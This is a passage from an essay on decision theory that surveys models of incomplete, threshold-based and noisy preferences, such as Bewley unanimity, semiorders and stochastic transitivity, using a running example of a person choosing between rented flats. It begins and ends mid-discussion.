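Two easy comparisons can be enough to give the viewer a set of utility functions. Suppose she has also seen flat D, which scores 5 for space and 5 for quiet, and she is sure that A and B are each at least as good as D. Flat D scores 5 whatever the weight *w* on space. Flat A scores 8 − 5*w*, which is at least 5 only if *w* is 0.6 or less. Flat B scores 3 + 5*w*, which is at least 5 only if *w* is 0.4 or more. Her two judgements therefore confine *w* to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Each weight in that range defines one utility function, with the scores as utilities.

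| Flat | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| A+ | 6.3 | 5.75 | 5.2 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A+ beats A by 0.2 to 0.3 at every weight in the range. But the viewer doesn't rank either flat against B, because A falls behind B at a weight of 0.5 and A+ does so at about 0.52. A flat with A's space would need a much higher quiet score, 10.5, to beat B at every weight in the range.

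To see that A+ is better than A, one has to compare them at the same weight. A's scores run from 5.0 to 6.0 and A+'s run from 5.2 to 6.3, so the two ranges overlap, and the ranges alone would not reveal the preference. (Some theories do work with utility intervals, including the one by Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*.)

The adviser only has to check the weights 0.4 and 0.6. Scores change linearly with *w*, so if one flat is at least as good as another at both weights, it is at least as good at every weight in between. The two functions at the ends therefore represent the same ranking as the whole range. Dubra and colleagues prove more generally that two sets of utility functions represent the same ranking exactly when they generate the same larger set through sums and positive multiples of their functions, added constants,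 and limits.

A set of utility functions also doesn't require some lottery to be exactly as good as the flat being viewed, the requirement that made Continuity so implausible for someone standing in a doorway. Suppose a lottery gives a dream flat, which scores 8 on both dimensions, with probability *p*, and otherwise a dismal flat, which scores 3 on both. The lottery scores 3 + 5*p* at every weight. Flat A is worth as much as a 60% chance of the dream flat if *w* is 0.4, but only as much as a 40% chance if *w* is 0.6. So the viewer prefers the lottery if the chance is at least 60%, prefers A if it is at most 40%, and has no preference in between. No lottery between these two flats is exactly as good to her as A, so she violates the standard Continuity axiom, much as Aumann's cocoa drinker does.

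She has never thought about most of these rankings. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) calls a collection of preferences a "basis" if all the others can be deduced from it by applying the axioms. In this example, her basis is the two comparisons with D, plus the assumption that a weighted average describes her concerns. The set describes what these commit her to, which is more than she could report at the door.

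The range of weights may mean that the viewer has an exact weight her adviser doesn't know, or that she is undecided and has no exact weight. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods for the first case, which treat one option as necessarily preferred to another if it comes out at least as good on every model that fits what the person has said. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. But if she has an exact weight, enough questions will show where B belongs. If she doesn't, her answers may be unstable, or the questions may lead her to form a preference she didn't have before.

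### When beliefs are uncertain too

Suppose the viewer has now settled on a weight of 0.4, so that A scores 6 and B scores 5, but no longer knows exactly what A will be like, because a developer may build next to it. Building would cut A's quiet score, and therefore its total, to 3. If the probability of building is *q*, A's expected score is 6 − 3*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is below one third. The viewer thinks that any probability from 20% to 50% is reasonable. A's expected score then ranges from 5.4, which is above B's score, to 4.5, which is below it, so she has no preference between the flats.

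The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of this kind in 1986, with one utility function and a set of probability functions. A person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. McCarthy and colleagues suggest this may be the earliest explicit example in decision theory of using unanimous agreement within a set to represent a ranking.

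People are often unsure of both their beliefs and their tastes. The simplest way to model this is to combine every acceptable probability function with every acceptable utility function. Nau notes that this model arises naturally when people assess the two separately, but he finds no compelling axioms that support it. A more general model uses a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. A couple choosing a flat together might be represented by two such pairs, one for each partner.

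Pairs are awkward because averaging two of them doesn't always produce another pair. Nau takes an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who published a theory of such preferences in 1995. On a scale where the worst prize is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, one partner gives some event a 10% chance and values a middling prize at 0.1. The other gives the event a 30% chance and values the prize at 0.4. A ticket that pays the middling prize if the event happens is worth 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 to one partner and 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12 to the other, for an average of 0.065. Since the average probability of the event is 0.2, the prize's value under the average is 0.065 / 0.2 = 0.325 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the same calculation gives 0.185 / 0.8, or about 0.23. So the prize's value under the average depends on whether the event happens, although it doesn't for either partner.

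Seidenfeld and colleagues then add two strict preferences to the ones the partners share: the middling prize is better than a 10% chance of the best prize, and worse than a 40% chance. Neither partner holds both of these preferences, because each considers the middling prize exactly as good as one of those chances. The new ranking satisfies all the axioms in their theory, yet no pair of a probability function and a utility function agrees with it, so nobody with precise beliefs and tastes could share it. Some valuations that do agree with it come arbitrarily close to being such a pair.

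Nau avoids this case by starting from "at least as good as" and assuming a strong form of continuity, but he runs into another difficulty in separating beliefs from tastes. The standard theory separates them with an axiom of state-independence. Roughly, if a person prefers one prize to another supposing that some event happens, she also prefers it supposing that any other event happens. When her preferences have gaps, she may have few preferences between prizes to carry over from one event to another, so the axiom constrains her preferences less. Nau proves that the usual axioms without Completeness guarantee at least one pair that agrees with the ranking in Aumann's one-way sense. To get a set of pairs that fully represents the ranking, he has to strengthen state-independence.

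In one of Nau's examples, the usual axioms imply only that a certain lottery is at least as good as a 50% chance of the best prize. They don't settle whether the person prefers it to a 54% chance, even though every pair that fits her stated preferences values the lottery at about 0.564 or more. Seidenfeld suggested that if the axioms rule out her preferring A to B, she should prefer B to A. Nau thinks one could adopt this principle as an extra axiom, but he gives a reason to doubt that rationality demands it. The purpose of dropping Completeness was to let people treat some options as not comparable. People should choose an option they prefer if there is one, but otherwise they can choose an option without preferring it.

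That caution seems right for describing first preferences. A person who couldn't consistently prefer the 54% chance doesn't necessarily prefer the lottery already. But an adviser has good reason to recommend the lottery to her, because it is the better choice whichever beliefs and tastes she settles on.

Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, start with the simpler question of whether a person would accept a given gamble. Someone who accepts several gambles must also accept any combination of them in positive amounts. They prove that, if there is a worst option, this theory is equivalent to the theory of incomplete preferences. In effect, preferring X to Y means accepting a trade that gives up Y to get X. They also show that the traditional form of state-independence amounts to assuming that beliefs and values are statistically independent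 within each complete model in the set, and they offer weaker versions.

A yes-or-no question about a single swap suits someone who has not yet deliberated. The rule that someone who accepts each of two swaps must also accept both together fits her less well, because she may like each swap but balk at making both if she hasn't worked out their combined effect.

### Choosing when the functions disagree

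A set of utility functions often does not identify a single best option, so the viewer needs a rule for choosing. She can start by discarding any option that does worse than some other option on every function. That removes A, because A+ is better at every weight. A stricter rule keeps only the options that are best on at least one function. A+ is best at a weight of 0.4 and B is best at 0.6, so the rule keeps both.

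The stricter rule gives a different result when one of the options is a compromise. Let flat E score 5.4 for both space and quiet. Neither A+ nor B beats it at every weight in the range, since A+ falls to 5.2 at one end and B falls to 5.0 at the other. But at any weight, either A+ or B scores more than 5.6, so E is never the best flat. So if the viewer expects to settle on a weight eventually, she has a good reason to drop E now.

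A cautious person who doesn't expect to settle might still like E because it never scores less than 5.4. That reason is weaker if she is willing to toss a coin, since an even chance of A+ or B has an expected score of at least 5.6 at every weight, so under the axioms she must prefer the coin toss to E.

Neither rule chooses between A+ and B. According to Schwarz, a popular answer is that either choice is acceptable. The viewer may then follow her lean towards B, even though many of the weights consistent with her concerns favour A+. These models are limited for prediction, however, because the set of weights doesn't include which way she leans, and that is mainly what a letting agent wants to know. To predict her choice, he would have to add a rule based on how she tends to react.

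The permissive answer can also cost her money over a series of choices. Schwarz imagines someone whose confidence in a claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays her £1.40 if the claim is true and costs her £1 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value ranging from −£0.52 to £0.92, so she is permitted to refuse each one. But taking both would earn her 40 pence whatever happened. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans, since taking both bets beats taking neither on every probability function. If the second offer comes as a surprise after she has refused the first, she has missed a sure gain she could not have foreseen.

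### Wide sets and exact boundaries

The main drawback of these models is that they may leave too much undecided. If an adviser knows only that a client prefers more money to less, the set contains every increasing utility function. He can then recommend one lottery over another only when it stochastically dominates the other. He therefore can't help with the kind of choice people want help with, such as Allais's choice between a sure $24,000 and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000.

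A set of probabilities can also fail to narrow when it should. In another of Schwarz's examples, an urn holds two balls, one white and the other either white or red. Someone with no opinion about the second ball has a set containing every probability from 0 to 1 that it is white. She draws a ball, sees that it is white and puts it back. Each probability *p* in her set then becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so 0.5 becomes about 0.67. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole range. Her set therefore stays the same however many white balls she draws, and her complete open-mindedness prevents her from learning. If she had started with a rough guess of 0.2 to 0.8, she would have learned from the first draw and moved to a range of about 0.33 to 0.89.

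Schwarz adds that updating a whole set generally takes more computation than updating a single probability function. That makes sets an awkward way to model people who have limited time to think.

People often object that single probabilities and utilities are too precise. Schwarz asks whether your credence in a nuclear war before 2100 is 0.31832 or 0.20993, and either answer seems wrong. The same objection applies to the boundaries of a set. If the weights run from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.6, the viewer prefers the lottery between the dream flat and the dismal flat to A when the chance of the dream flat is 60%, but has no preference when it is 59.9%. She is unlikely to know these two boundaries any better than she knows a single exact weight.

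A defender could reply that the boundaries only reflect which questions she has been asked. She arrived at 0.4 and 0.6 by comparing A and B with a flat that scored 5 on both dimensions. If that flat had scored 5.2, the same two answers would have given a range from 0.44 to 0.56. This explains why the boundaries are so precise, but it also means that the set summarizes what she has told the adviser rather than describing how undecided she is.

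A more convincing argument is that misplacing a boundary usually does less harm than choosing a single weight. If the adviser assumes a weight of 0.45 when the viewer's concerns don't settle the matter, he will tell her with unjustified confidence that A is better than B. If he assumes a range from 0.4 to 0.6 when he should have used 0.38 to 0.62, he will be wrong only about flats whose order changes near the ends of the range. Even then, he will recommend a flat that most of the acceptable weights support. When in doubt, he can widen the range, which may force him to withdraw a recommendation but will never make him reverse one. If he widens it to run from 0 to 1, he can still tell her to take A+ over A, but he can no longer tell her that A is better than D.

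## Models with weaker forms of transitivity: thresholds, cycles and noise

A set of utility functions allows gaps in the viewer's ranking but keeps Transitivity in full, including the transitivity of indifference. That is implausible for anyone judging by eye or by taste. For example, a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two violates it.

### Differences too small to notice

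Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory for people like the coffee drinker. A person prefers X to Y only if X's utility is higher by more than a threshold, the just noticeable difference. If we measure utility so that the threshold is 1, then

X ≻ Y if and only if *u*(X) > *u*(Y) + 1.

Suppose four flats have utilities of 5, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.2, and a viewer prefers one flat to another only if its utility is more than 1 higher. Neighbours differ by 0.4 and flats two steps apart by 0.8, so she is indifferent between them. The first and last differ by 1.2, so she prefers the last. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, but her strict preference is, because if X's utility exceeds Y's by more than 1 and Y's exceeds Z's by more than 1, then X's exceeds Z's by more than 2.

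Luce called such a ranking a semiorder. For a finite number of options, three conditions guarantee that a utility function with a constant threshold exists, a result usually credited to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes:

1. Nothing is preferred to itself.
2. If X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, then X ≻ W or Z ≻ Y.
3. If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then for every W, X ≻ W or W ≻ Z.

Under condition 2, the winner with the higher utility must also beat the option that the other winner beat. Condition 3 holds because X and Z are more than two thresholds apart, so no W can be within one threshold of both. Luce's own version also lets the threshold vary with the level of utility.

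Bouyssou and Marchant explain that dropping condition 3 leaves an interval order. *Semiorders Induced by Uniform Random Points* (Biró and Boone, 2025) defines both semiorders and interval orders using intervals on a line. One option ranks above another when its whole interval lies above the other's. In a semiorder, all the intervals have the same length. An interval order allows unequal lengths, which suit a viewer who knows her current flat well but has seen the new one for five minutes.

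Luce counted close pairs as indifferent. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) points out that even Aumann's weak form of utility function then fails. It would have to give neighbouring flats the same utility, so the first and last flats would also have the same utility, although the viewer prefers the last. Later writers allow close pairs to be unranked instead, which removes the problem.

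Semiorders make testable predictions. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) identifies exactly which patterns of consumer demand are consistent with a semiorder. The flats example gives a simpler test. Let B+ be flat B with slightly more space, scoring 8.5 for space and 3 for quiet. The viewer prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so condition 2 requires her to prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. If her weight on space could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, she has neither preference, which violates the condition.

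This pattern is easy to produce and rules out both semiorders and interval orders. Thresholds describe how finely someone can judge along one scale. They work for flats that differ mainly in size, but the viewer has trouble comparing A and B because it requires trading one advantage against another.

Luce's theory also doesn't cover what a person picks when she can't tell two options apart. Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* (2018) covers this case by combining thresholds with random choice.

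### Comparing one flat's worst case with another's best

A's scores (5.0 to 6.0) overlap with A+'s (5.2 to 6.3) across the range of weights. An interval rule therefore gives the viewer no preference between them, although A+ is quieter and just as large.

That looks like a reason to reject interval rules, but Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, use one because people make this kind of mistake. In their model, the ranges come from uncertain beliefs. A person has a utility function and two sets of probability functions, C and D, with at least one member in common. She prefers X to Y when

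lowest expected utility of X over C > highest expected utility of Y over D.

In the simplest case, C and D are the same. They might differ if Y is an established medical treatment and X is a new one that a cautious patient holds to a stricter standard.

The viewer in the earlier example has settled on a weight of 0.4 but fears that a developer will build next to A, which would cut its score from 6 to 3. She puts the chance of building at 20% to 50%, so A's expected score is between 4.5 and 5.4. A+ scores 0.3 more either way, so its expected score is between 4.8 and 5.7. The ranges overlap, so she has no preference between A and A+, even though A+ is better whatever the developer does.

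She has violated monotonicity, the principle that an option with a better outcome in every state is the better option. Echenique and colleagues prove that a twofold preference satisfies monotonicity only if it is an ordinary expected utility preference. They have in mind someone who knows roughly what each option leads to but can't trace how the outcomes depend on the state of the world. Their example is the Romans, who added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microbes.

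Under the model's main axiom, someone who can rank neither X nor Y against some sure thing can't rank X against Y either. Flat B is sure to score 5, which falls inside the ranges for both A and A+, so a preference for A+ over A would refute the model. Most people who saw A and A+ side by side would surely prefer A+. The model is more plausible if the viewer saw A in March and A+ in May, and remembers only how good each seemed overall.

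It is also plausible where the connection between options is hard to see, as in a second-price auction. Suppose a mug is worth $8 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid will be $6 or $9. Bidding $8 earns her $2 against the low rival and nothing against the high one. Bidding $10 also earns $2 against the low rival but loses $1 against the high one, so it is never better. If she thinks the chance of a low rival is between 30% and 70%, her expected profit is between $0.60 and $1.40 if she bids $8, and between −$0.10 and $1.10 if she bids $10. The ranges overlap, so she may overbid. If she narrows the chance to between 60% and 70%, the ranges become $1.20 to $1.40 and $0.80 to $1.10, and she prefers to bid $8. The model predicts that clearer beliefs about rivals will reduce overbidding, even though the best bid doesn't depend on those beliefs.

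### Keeping sound tastes while relaxing both axioms

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, keep monotonicity and relax Completeness and Transitivity instead. They assume a person ranks all sure outcomes completely and transitively, so any incompleteness or intransitivity comes from her beliefs. For uncertain options, they keep Independence and a form of Continuity. They require transitivity across two comparisons only when, in one of them, the preferred option does at least as well as the other in every state.

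Preferences that meet these conditions have a simple description, which builds on work by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper. It is as if the person had several selves, each with its own set of beliefs. She finds X at least as good as Y if at least one self does so on all its beliefs. In symbols,

X ≽ Y if and only if max over selves of [min over that self's beliefs of (expected utility of X − expected utility of Y)] ≥ 0.

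Nakamura and Yanagita call these generalized Bewley preferences. With a single self, they reduce to Bewley's unanimity rule, which is transitive but incomplete. If each self has exactly one belief, they become "justifiable" preferences, in which any one belief can justify a comparison. Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive.

First preferences may be better modelled with moods than with selves. Suppose the viewer puts the chance of building at 20% to 30% when hopeful and 40% to 50% when gloomy. Flat A's expected score is then 5.1 to 5.4 when the viewer is hopeful and 4.5 to 4.8 when gloomy. Flat B scores 5, so the viewer favours A when hopeful and B when gloomy, and each counts as at least as good as the other. Now add flat F, which is certain to score 5.1. B is at least as good as A because of the gloomy mood, and A is at least as good as F because of the hopeful one, but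 F is plainly better than B.

A modest form of transitivity rules out this reversal. It requires that if one sure thing is at least as good as some uncertain option, and that option is at least as good as a second sure thing, then the first sure thing is at least as good as the second. Nakamura and Yanagita show that people who satisfy this condition act on a comparison only if some self supports the comparison under all of that self's beliefs and every self supports it under at least one belief. In the gloomy mood, no belief values A as high as 5.1, so the viewer no longer finds A at least as good as F. She also stops ranking A against B.

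Requiring completeness has the opposite effect, since either kind of support is then enough. Suppose a viewer has only one mood and a range of 20% to 50%. Some of her beliefs support A and others support B, so the model makes her ranking complete by treating her indecision as indifference. If she satisfies both requirements, the model averages the two kinds of support. A is at best 0.4 better than B and at worst 0.5 worse, for an average of −0.05, so she slightly prefers B.

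All these versions predict that she prefers A+ to A in any mood. Having no preference between them would count against generalized Bewley preferences and in favour of the twofold kind. A cycle among sure things would refute both. But an observer would see the moody viewer pick A on some days and B on others, rather than see indifference, and might want to know how often she picks each.

### Putting probabilities on choices

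Let *p*(X, Y) be the probability that someone picks X when offered X and Y. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) sets out three ways to extend transitivity to such probabilities. Each applies when *p*(X, Y) and *p*(Y, Z) are both at least one half. The last column is for the case where *p*(X, Y) is 70% and *p*(Y, Z) is 80%.

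| Stochastic transitivity | *p*(X, Z) must be at least | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 50% |
| Moderate | the smaller of the two | 70% |
| Strong | the larger of the two | 80% |

Strong transitivity follows if choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility, but the example of the flats shows why that assumption is too simple. If the viewer picks A over B half the time and A+ over A every time, strong transitivity requires her to pick A+ over B every time, only because of its windows.

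*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a model that avoids this. It divides the difference in utility by a distance between the options, so that similar options are easier to compare. For example, suppose the probability of choosing X is one half plus the difference in utility divided by the distance, and the distance is the total difference in space and quiet. With a weight of 0.5 on space, A+ has 0.25 more utility than either A or B. Its distance from A is 0.5, so the viewer picks it over A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 = 100%. Its distance from B is 10.5, so she picks it over B only 52% of the time. The model can therefore handle the small improvements that the threshold model could not. He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity is the model's only testable implication, so picking X over Z 60% of the time in the table's example would refute the model.

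McCausland and colleagues tested these conditions on 1,042 Canadian adults, who chose among things like pizzas, hotel rooms and films. Each of the 32 categories had five options. About 40 people saw each possible menu of two or more options, and each person saw only one menu per category. The evidence for each condition was measured with a Bayes factor, which shows how much better the data fit a model that imposes the condition than a baseline model that doesn't. With a baseline that treated each menu separately, the data favoured weak transitivity in 31 categories and moderate transitivity in 28. The Bayes factors for weak transitivity were modest, at most about 8.5, but the highest for moderate transitivity exceeded 100. With a baseline that linked the menus and fitted the choices better, the highest Bayes factors fell to about 1.7 for weak transitivity and 9 for moderate. The evidence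 on strong transitivity was mixed, and it was very strongly negative for ways of dividing $100 among charities.

These results are useful to a letting agent forecasting what a crowd of viewers will choose. They provide little evidence about whether any individual's preferences form a cycle, since nobody saw enough menus to reveal one. A crowd's preferences can also form a cycle even if no member's do. McCausland and colleagues give the classic example of three people who rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two-thirds prefer X to Y and two-thirds prefer Y to Z, but only one-third prefer X to Z.

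One person whose ranking changes with her mood could produce the same figures. So even if the viewer picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X most of the time, she may never hold a cyclic ranking on any one day.

### Are there real cycles beneath the noise?

Some plausible habits of choice would produce real cycles. Suppose the viewer compares flats on space first, and considers quiet only when the difference in space is too small to notice, say 1.5 points or less. Flat G scores 5 for space and 7 for quiet, H scores 6 and 5, and J scores 7 and 3. She prefers G to H and H to J because the first flat in each pair is quieter, but she prefers J to G because J has more space. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines it with a separate threshold for each attribute and a random pick if no difference is noticeable.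 Unlike Luce's viewer, who is indifferent between close options, she breaks the tie with a second attribute, which creates the cycle.

Tversky reported cycles of this type in 1969, but careless answers can also look like cycles. Suppose someone ranks X above Y above Z and gets each pairwise comparison wrong 20% of the time. Her answers will form a cycle if she errs only on X and Z (0.8 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 12.8%) or only on the other two pairs (0.2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 3.2%). She will therefore appear to have a cycle 16% of the time, even though her preferences are transitive. At an error rate of 10%, the figure is 9%. Lee, Amir and Ariely found that people made fewer cycles when they relied on their feelings, but this may simply be because they made fewer mistakes.

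Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, separated slips from real cycles by asking each question twice in the same block of trials, in slightly different versions. Their 100 participants chose between lotteries like these:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Best | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 |
| Middle | 90% chance of $96, 10% of $12 |
| Worst | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |

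Best stochastically dominates Middle, and Middle dominates Worst, but people chose Worst over Best in 64% of first-block choices between the two. The figure was 8% when the layout split the prizes so that they lined up. Birnbaum had earlier suspected that people might notice dominance in the simpler comparisons but miss it between Best and Worst. They would then prefer Best to Middle, Middle to Worst and Worst to Best.

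In the first block, 35 participants gave different answers to the two versions of the choice between Best and Worst. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, the two differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 35% when *e* is about 0.23. Applying the same reasoning to all three choices gives an estimate of how many people hold each ranking, after allowing for errors.

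Thirteen people showed the predicted cycle in their answers to one version and 17 in their answers to the other, but only three showed it in both. Birnbaum and colleagues estimate that 8% of participants truly had cyclic preferences in the first block, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 21%. A model with no cyclic preferences fitted about as well. By the last block the estimate was zero, with an interval from 0 to 5%. Only one participant repeated the cycle more often than any other pattern.

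An estimated 57% of people began by ranking Worst first, then Best, then Middle, which is transitive but wrong. With practice, many of them switched to the correct order, whose share rose from 18% to 56%. Both rankings are transitive, so transitivity did not show that people had understood the lotteries.

The experiment tests one way cycles could arise, but tests of other ways have also found little evidence of them. Birnbaum and colleagues list several attempts to replicate Tversky's cycles that found few people choosing as his rule predicts. They also cite experiments in which choosing by anticipated regret, or by counting advantages, would have produced cycles, but the cycles didn't appear. Few people, then, seem to choose like the viewer whose preferences among flats A, B and C formed a cycle because she counted features.

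This is good evidence about people who have had some practice, but weaker evidence about first preferences. The first block is the closest to those, and its interval extends to 21%. Answers in that block also typically took around ten seconds, compared with two to four in the last block, so they weren't snap judgments.

The error model also cannot represent someone who hasn't formed a preference. If the viewer ticks boxes at random because she is undecided, the model treats her as having a true ranking that she often misreports. A high error rate in the first block could reflect carelessness, indecision or both, and telling them apart would require at least an experiment that lets people decline to choose.

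One remaining argument for real cycles concerns unfamiliar options. Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed in 2015 that when people don't know what counts as a good score on some dimension, they judge it using the pair of options in front of them. Their choices can then form a cycle even though each is sensible in its own context. Birnbaum and colleagues consider the methods behind this claim not definitive and suggest re-analysing the data with their own model. First-time renters who don't know how much quiet is normal would be good subjects for testing the claim.

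## Models that link first and considered preferences

A first-time renter may rank the same flats differently once she knows how much quiet to expect. The models described so far would represent her earlier and later rankings separately, each with its own gaps, thresholds or noise. But both rankings belong to the same person, and how she ranks the flats on first viewing often helps predict how she will rank them after an hour's thought.

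There are 24 ways to rank four flats without ties. If thinking could change a ranking in any way, a viewer's first ranking would leave all 24 possible for her considered ranking, and if thinking never changed anything, only one would be possible. A model that links the two rankings is useful when it allows a number in between. It can also reveal failures that testing either ranking alone would miss. Her ranking at the door and her ranking an hour later might both be complete and transitive, but the change between them might still make no sense, such as if she favours the noisiest flat only after remembering how badly she sleeps.

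### Deliberation that stresses one attribute

Ertemel compares one person's choices before and after an intervention that stresses one of two attributes. Suppose a friend reminds the viewer about her sleep, which stresses quiet. The model then makes three assumptions:

1. In each mode, she chooses consistently from lists of any length. If she splits a list in two, picks a winner from each part and chooses between the winners, she ends up with the flat she would have picked from the whole list.
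2. Before the reminder, she never picks a flat over one that is at least as good for both space and quiet and better for one of them.
3. If the reminder reverses her choice between two flats, her new choice is the quieter one.

The model therefore allows a switch from B to A, because A is quieter. A switch from A to B, or between two equally quiet flats, would refute it. The model also allows her to listen to her friend's reminder and still want the large living room.

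Suppose she first ranks the flats B, A+, D, A, as she would with a weight of 0.62 on space. Two of these preferences, A+ over D and A+ over A, favour the quieter flat. Ertemel calls such preferences protected and proves that a considered ranking is compatible with the model if and only if it keeps all of them. That leaves eight of the 24 rankings, since A+ must stay above D and A while B can go anywhere. From the full list she will pick A+ or B, though the model doesn't determine which. If someone else has taken B, she will pick A+.

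A single choice after the reminder rules out more rankings. If she now picks A over B, transitivity also puts A+ above B, though she hasn't been asked about that pair. Only three rankings remain, and A+ is first in all of them. If she then chose B over A+, her preferences would form a cycle, and no considered ranking would fit. More generally, her considered choices fit the model if and only if they form no cycle when combined with the protected preferences. A cycle shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

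If her first and considered picks differ, the considered pick must be quieter and less roomy than the first, however long the list. Several reminders, each stressing quiet at least as much as the last, can only move her toward quieter, less roomy flats. Choosing among B, D and A+, she might go from B to D and then to A+, but she could never return to an earlier pick after leaving it.

When no two flats are equally quiet, the considered ranking also lies between the first ranking and the ranking by quiet alone, in the sense that the number of pairs she reverses and the number on which she still disagrees with the quiet ranking always add up to the original number of disagreements. This is because every reversal brings her closer to the quiet ranking. For example, her first ranking disagrees with the quiet ranking (A+, A, D, B) on four pairs. If she ends up with A+, A, B, D, she has reversed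 three of those pairs and still disagrees on one.

The model's main weakness is that the researcher has to know independently which attribute the deliberation stressed. If a researcher inferred from a switch from B to A that the viewer had been thinking about quiet, they would have inferred the opposite from the opposite switch, so a single pair could never refute the model. The model is therefore better suited to planned reminders than to an hour of unsupervised thought. The first assumption is also demanding. It is equivalent to a strict ranking of all the flats in each mode, so it excludes someone who has no preference between A and B at the door.

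The model also determines the whole considered ranking only when every first preference is protected, in which case the considered ranking is the same as the first. If thinking could change her mind, at least two considered rankings remain possible. This limitation is reasonable for a model that assumes nothing about how much space she would give up for a given amount of quiet.

### What a person can defend and what she chooses

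Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, link two rankings of a person's options. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that she is wrong to make it. The objective ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, but the subjective one is complete because she has to choose something.

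Both rankings come from one utility function and one set of probabilities of the kind Bewley used. In the developer example, the chance that the developer builds is between 20% and 50%, so flat A's expected score is between 4.5 and 5.4, while flat B's score is a certain 5. The viewer can't prove that either flat is better, so her objective ranking doesn't rank them.

Two axioms connect the rankings:

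- **Consistency:** if she can defend the claim that X is at least as good as Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y when she chooses.
- **Caution:** if she can't defend the claim that an uncertain option is at least as good as a sure one, she ranks the sure one at least as high when she chooses.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, with some standard assumptions about each ranking, these axioms imply two rules. Under the first, she can defend a preference when every probability in the set supports it. Under the second, she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. A's lowest is 4.5, which is below B's, so she takes B. Between A+ and A, she takes A+, a choice she can also defend. The model therefore predicts which flat she will sign for, which Bewley's unanimity rule alone does not.

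Independence holds for the objective ranking but not for the subjective one. Suppose she has no idea whether the developer will build. One ticket pays £10 if he builds and another pays £10 if he doesn't. She can't defend either choice, so she treats the tickets as equal. Now mix each with an even chance of the first ticket. The first ticket is unchanged, but the second becomes an even chance of £10 whatever the developer does. She may now prefer the second because its odds are known, although Independence requires her to remain indifferent. Gilboa and colleagues think she need not be embarrassed by this violation. But a preference she can prove should still hold after the mixing, because she can add the standard argument for Independence to her proof.

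Caution is much harder to accept than Consistency. If B were sure to score only 4.6, A would be better at any chance of building below about 47%, which covers most of her range, yet Caution would still require her to choose B. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is extreme. Without it, her choices may reflect only some of the probabilities in the set, or just one. For example, a viewer who settles on 30% values A at 5.1 and takes it. Consistency alone therefore permits either flat, and the prediction that she will take B depends on Caution.

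These two rankings resemble considered and gut preferences in that the model describes someone who has to act when her reasons don't settle the matter. At five to twelve, the viewer can argue for a few comparisons, but she still has to sign a lease.

But a subjectively rational preference has to survive criticism, whereas people may abandon a gut preference at the first objection. A considered preference also needn't be able to persuade other people. After an hour's thought, the viewer may stand by her guess of 30% without being able to convince anyone else. The gaps in the objective ranking come only from uncertain beliefs. The model assumes that she can rank all sure outcomes, so it doesn't cover a viewer torn between space and quiet.

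Consistency limits the analogy. If the complete ranking stood for gut preferences, Consistency would mean that people's gut preferences never contradict a preference they could defend, but people do choose dominated lotteries. If the incomplete ranking stood for first preferences and the complete one for considered preferences, Consistency would mean that deliberation adds preferences without reversing any, so the viewer could never switch from B to A. This second reading suits someone who has only a few firm preferences at first, such as A+ over A, and works out the rest later.

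Gilboa and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Mandler that may be closer to gut choice, since it combines incomplete "psychological preferences" with complete "revealed preferences" that may be intransitive.

### Paying to find out what one wants

Thinking also takes effort, and a person may not consider it worthwhile. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, study someone who chooses between menus (lists of options from which she will choose later) before she has worked out her tastes.

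Suppose the viewer considers it equally likely that A is worth 10 to her and B nothing, or the reverse. Thinking reveals which case is true but lowers her payoff by 2. We can compare the menu containing both flats with a guaranteed option worth 8, and then with a coin toss between the two.

| What she faces | If she thinks | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The menu of A and B | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 |
| An even chance of the menu or a sure 8, choosing *before* the toss | 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 8 − 2 = 7 | 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 8 = 6.5 |
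| The same, choosing *after* the toss | 0.5 · (10 − 2) + 0.5 · 8 = 8 | 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 8 = 6.5 |

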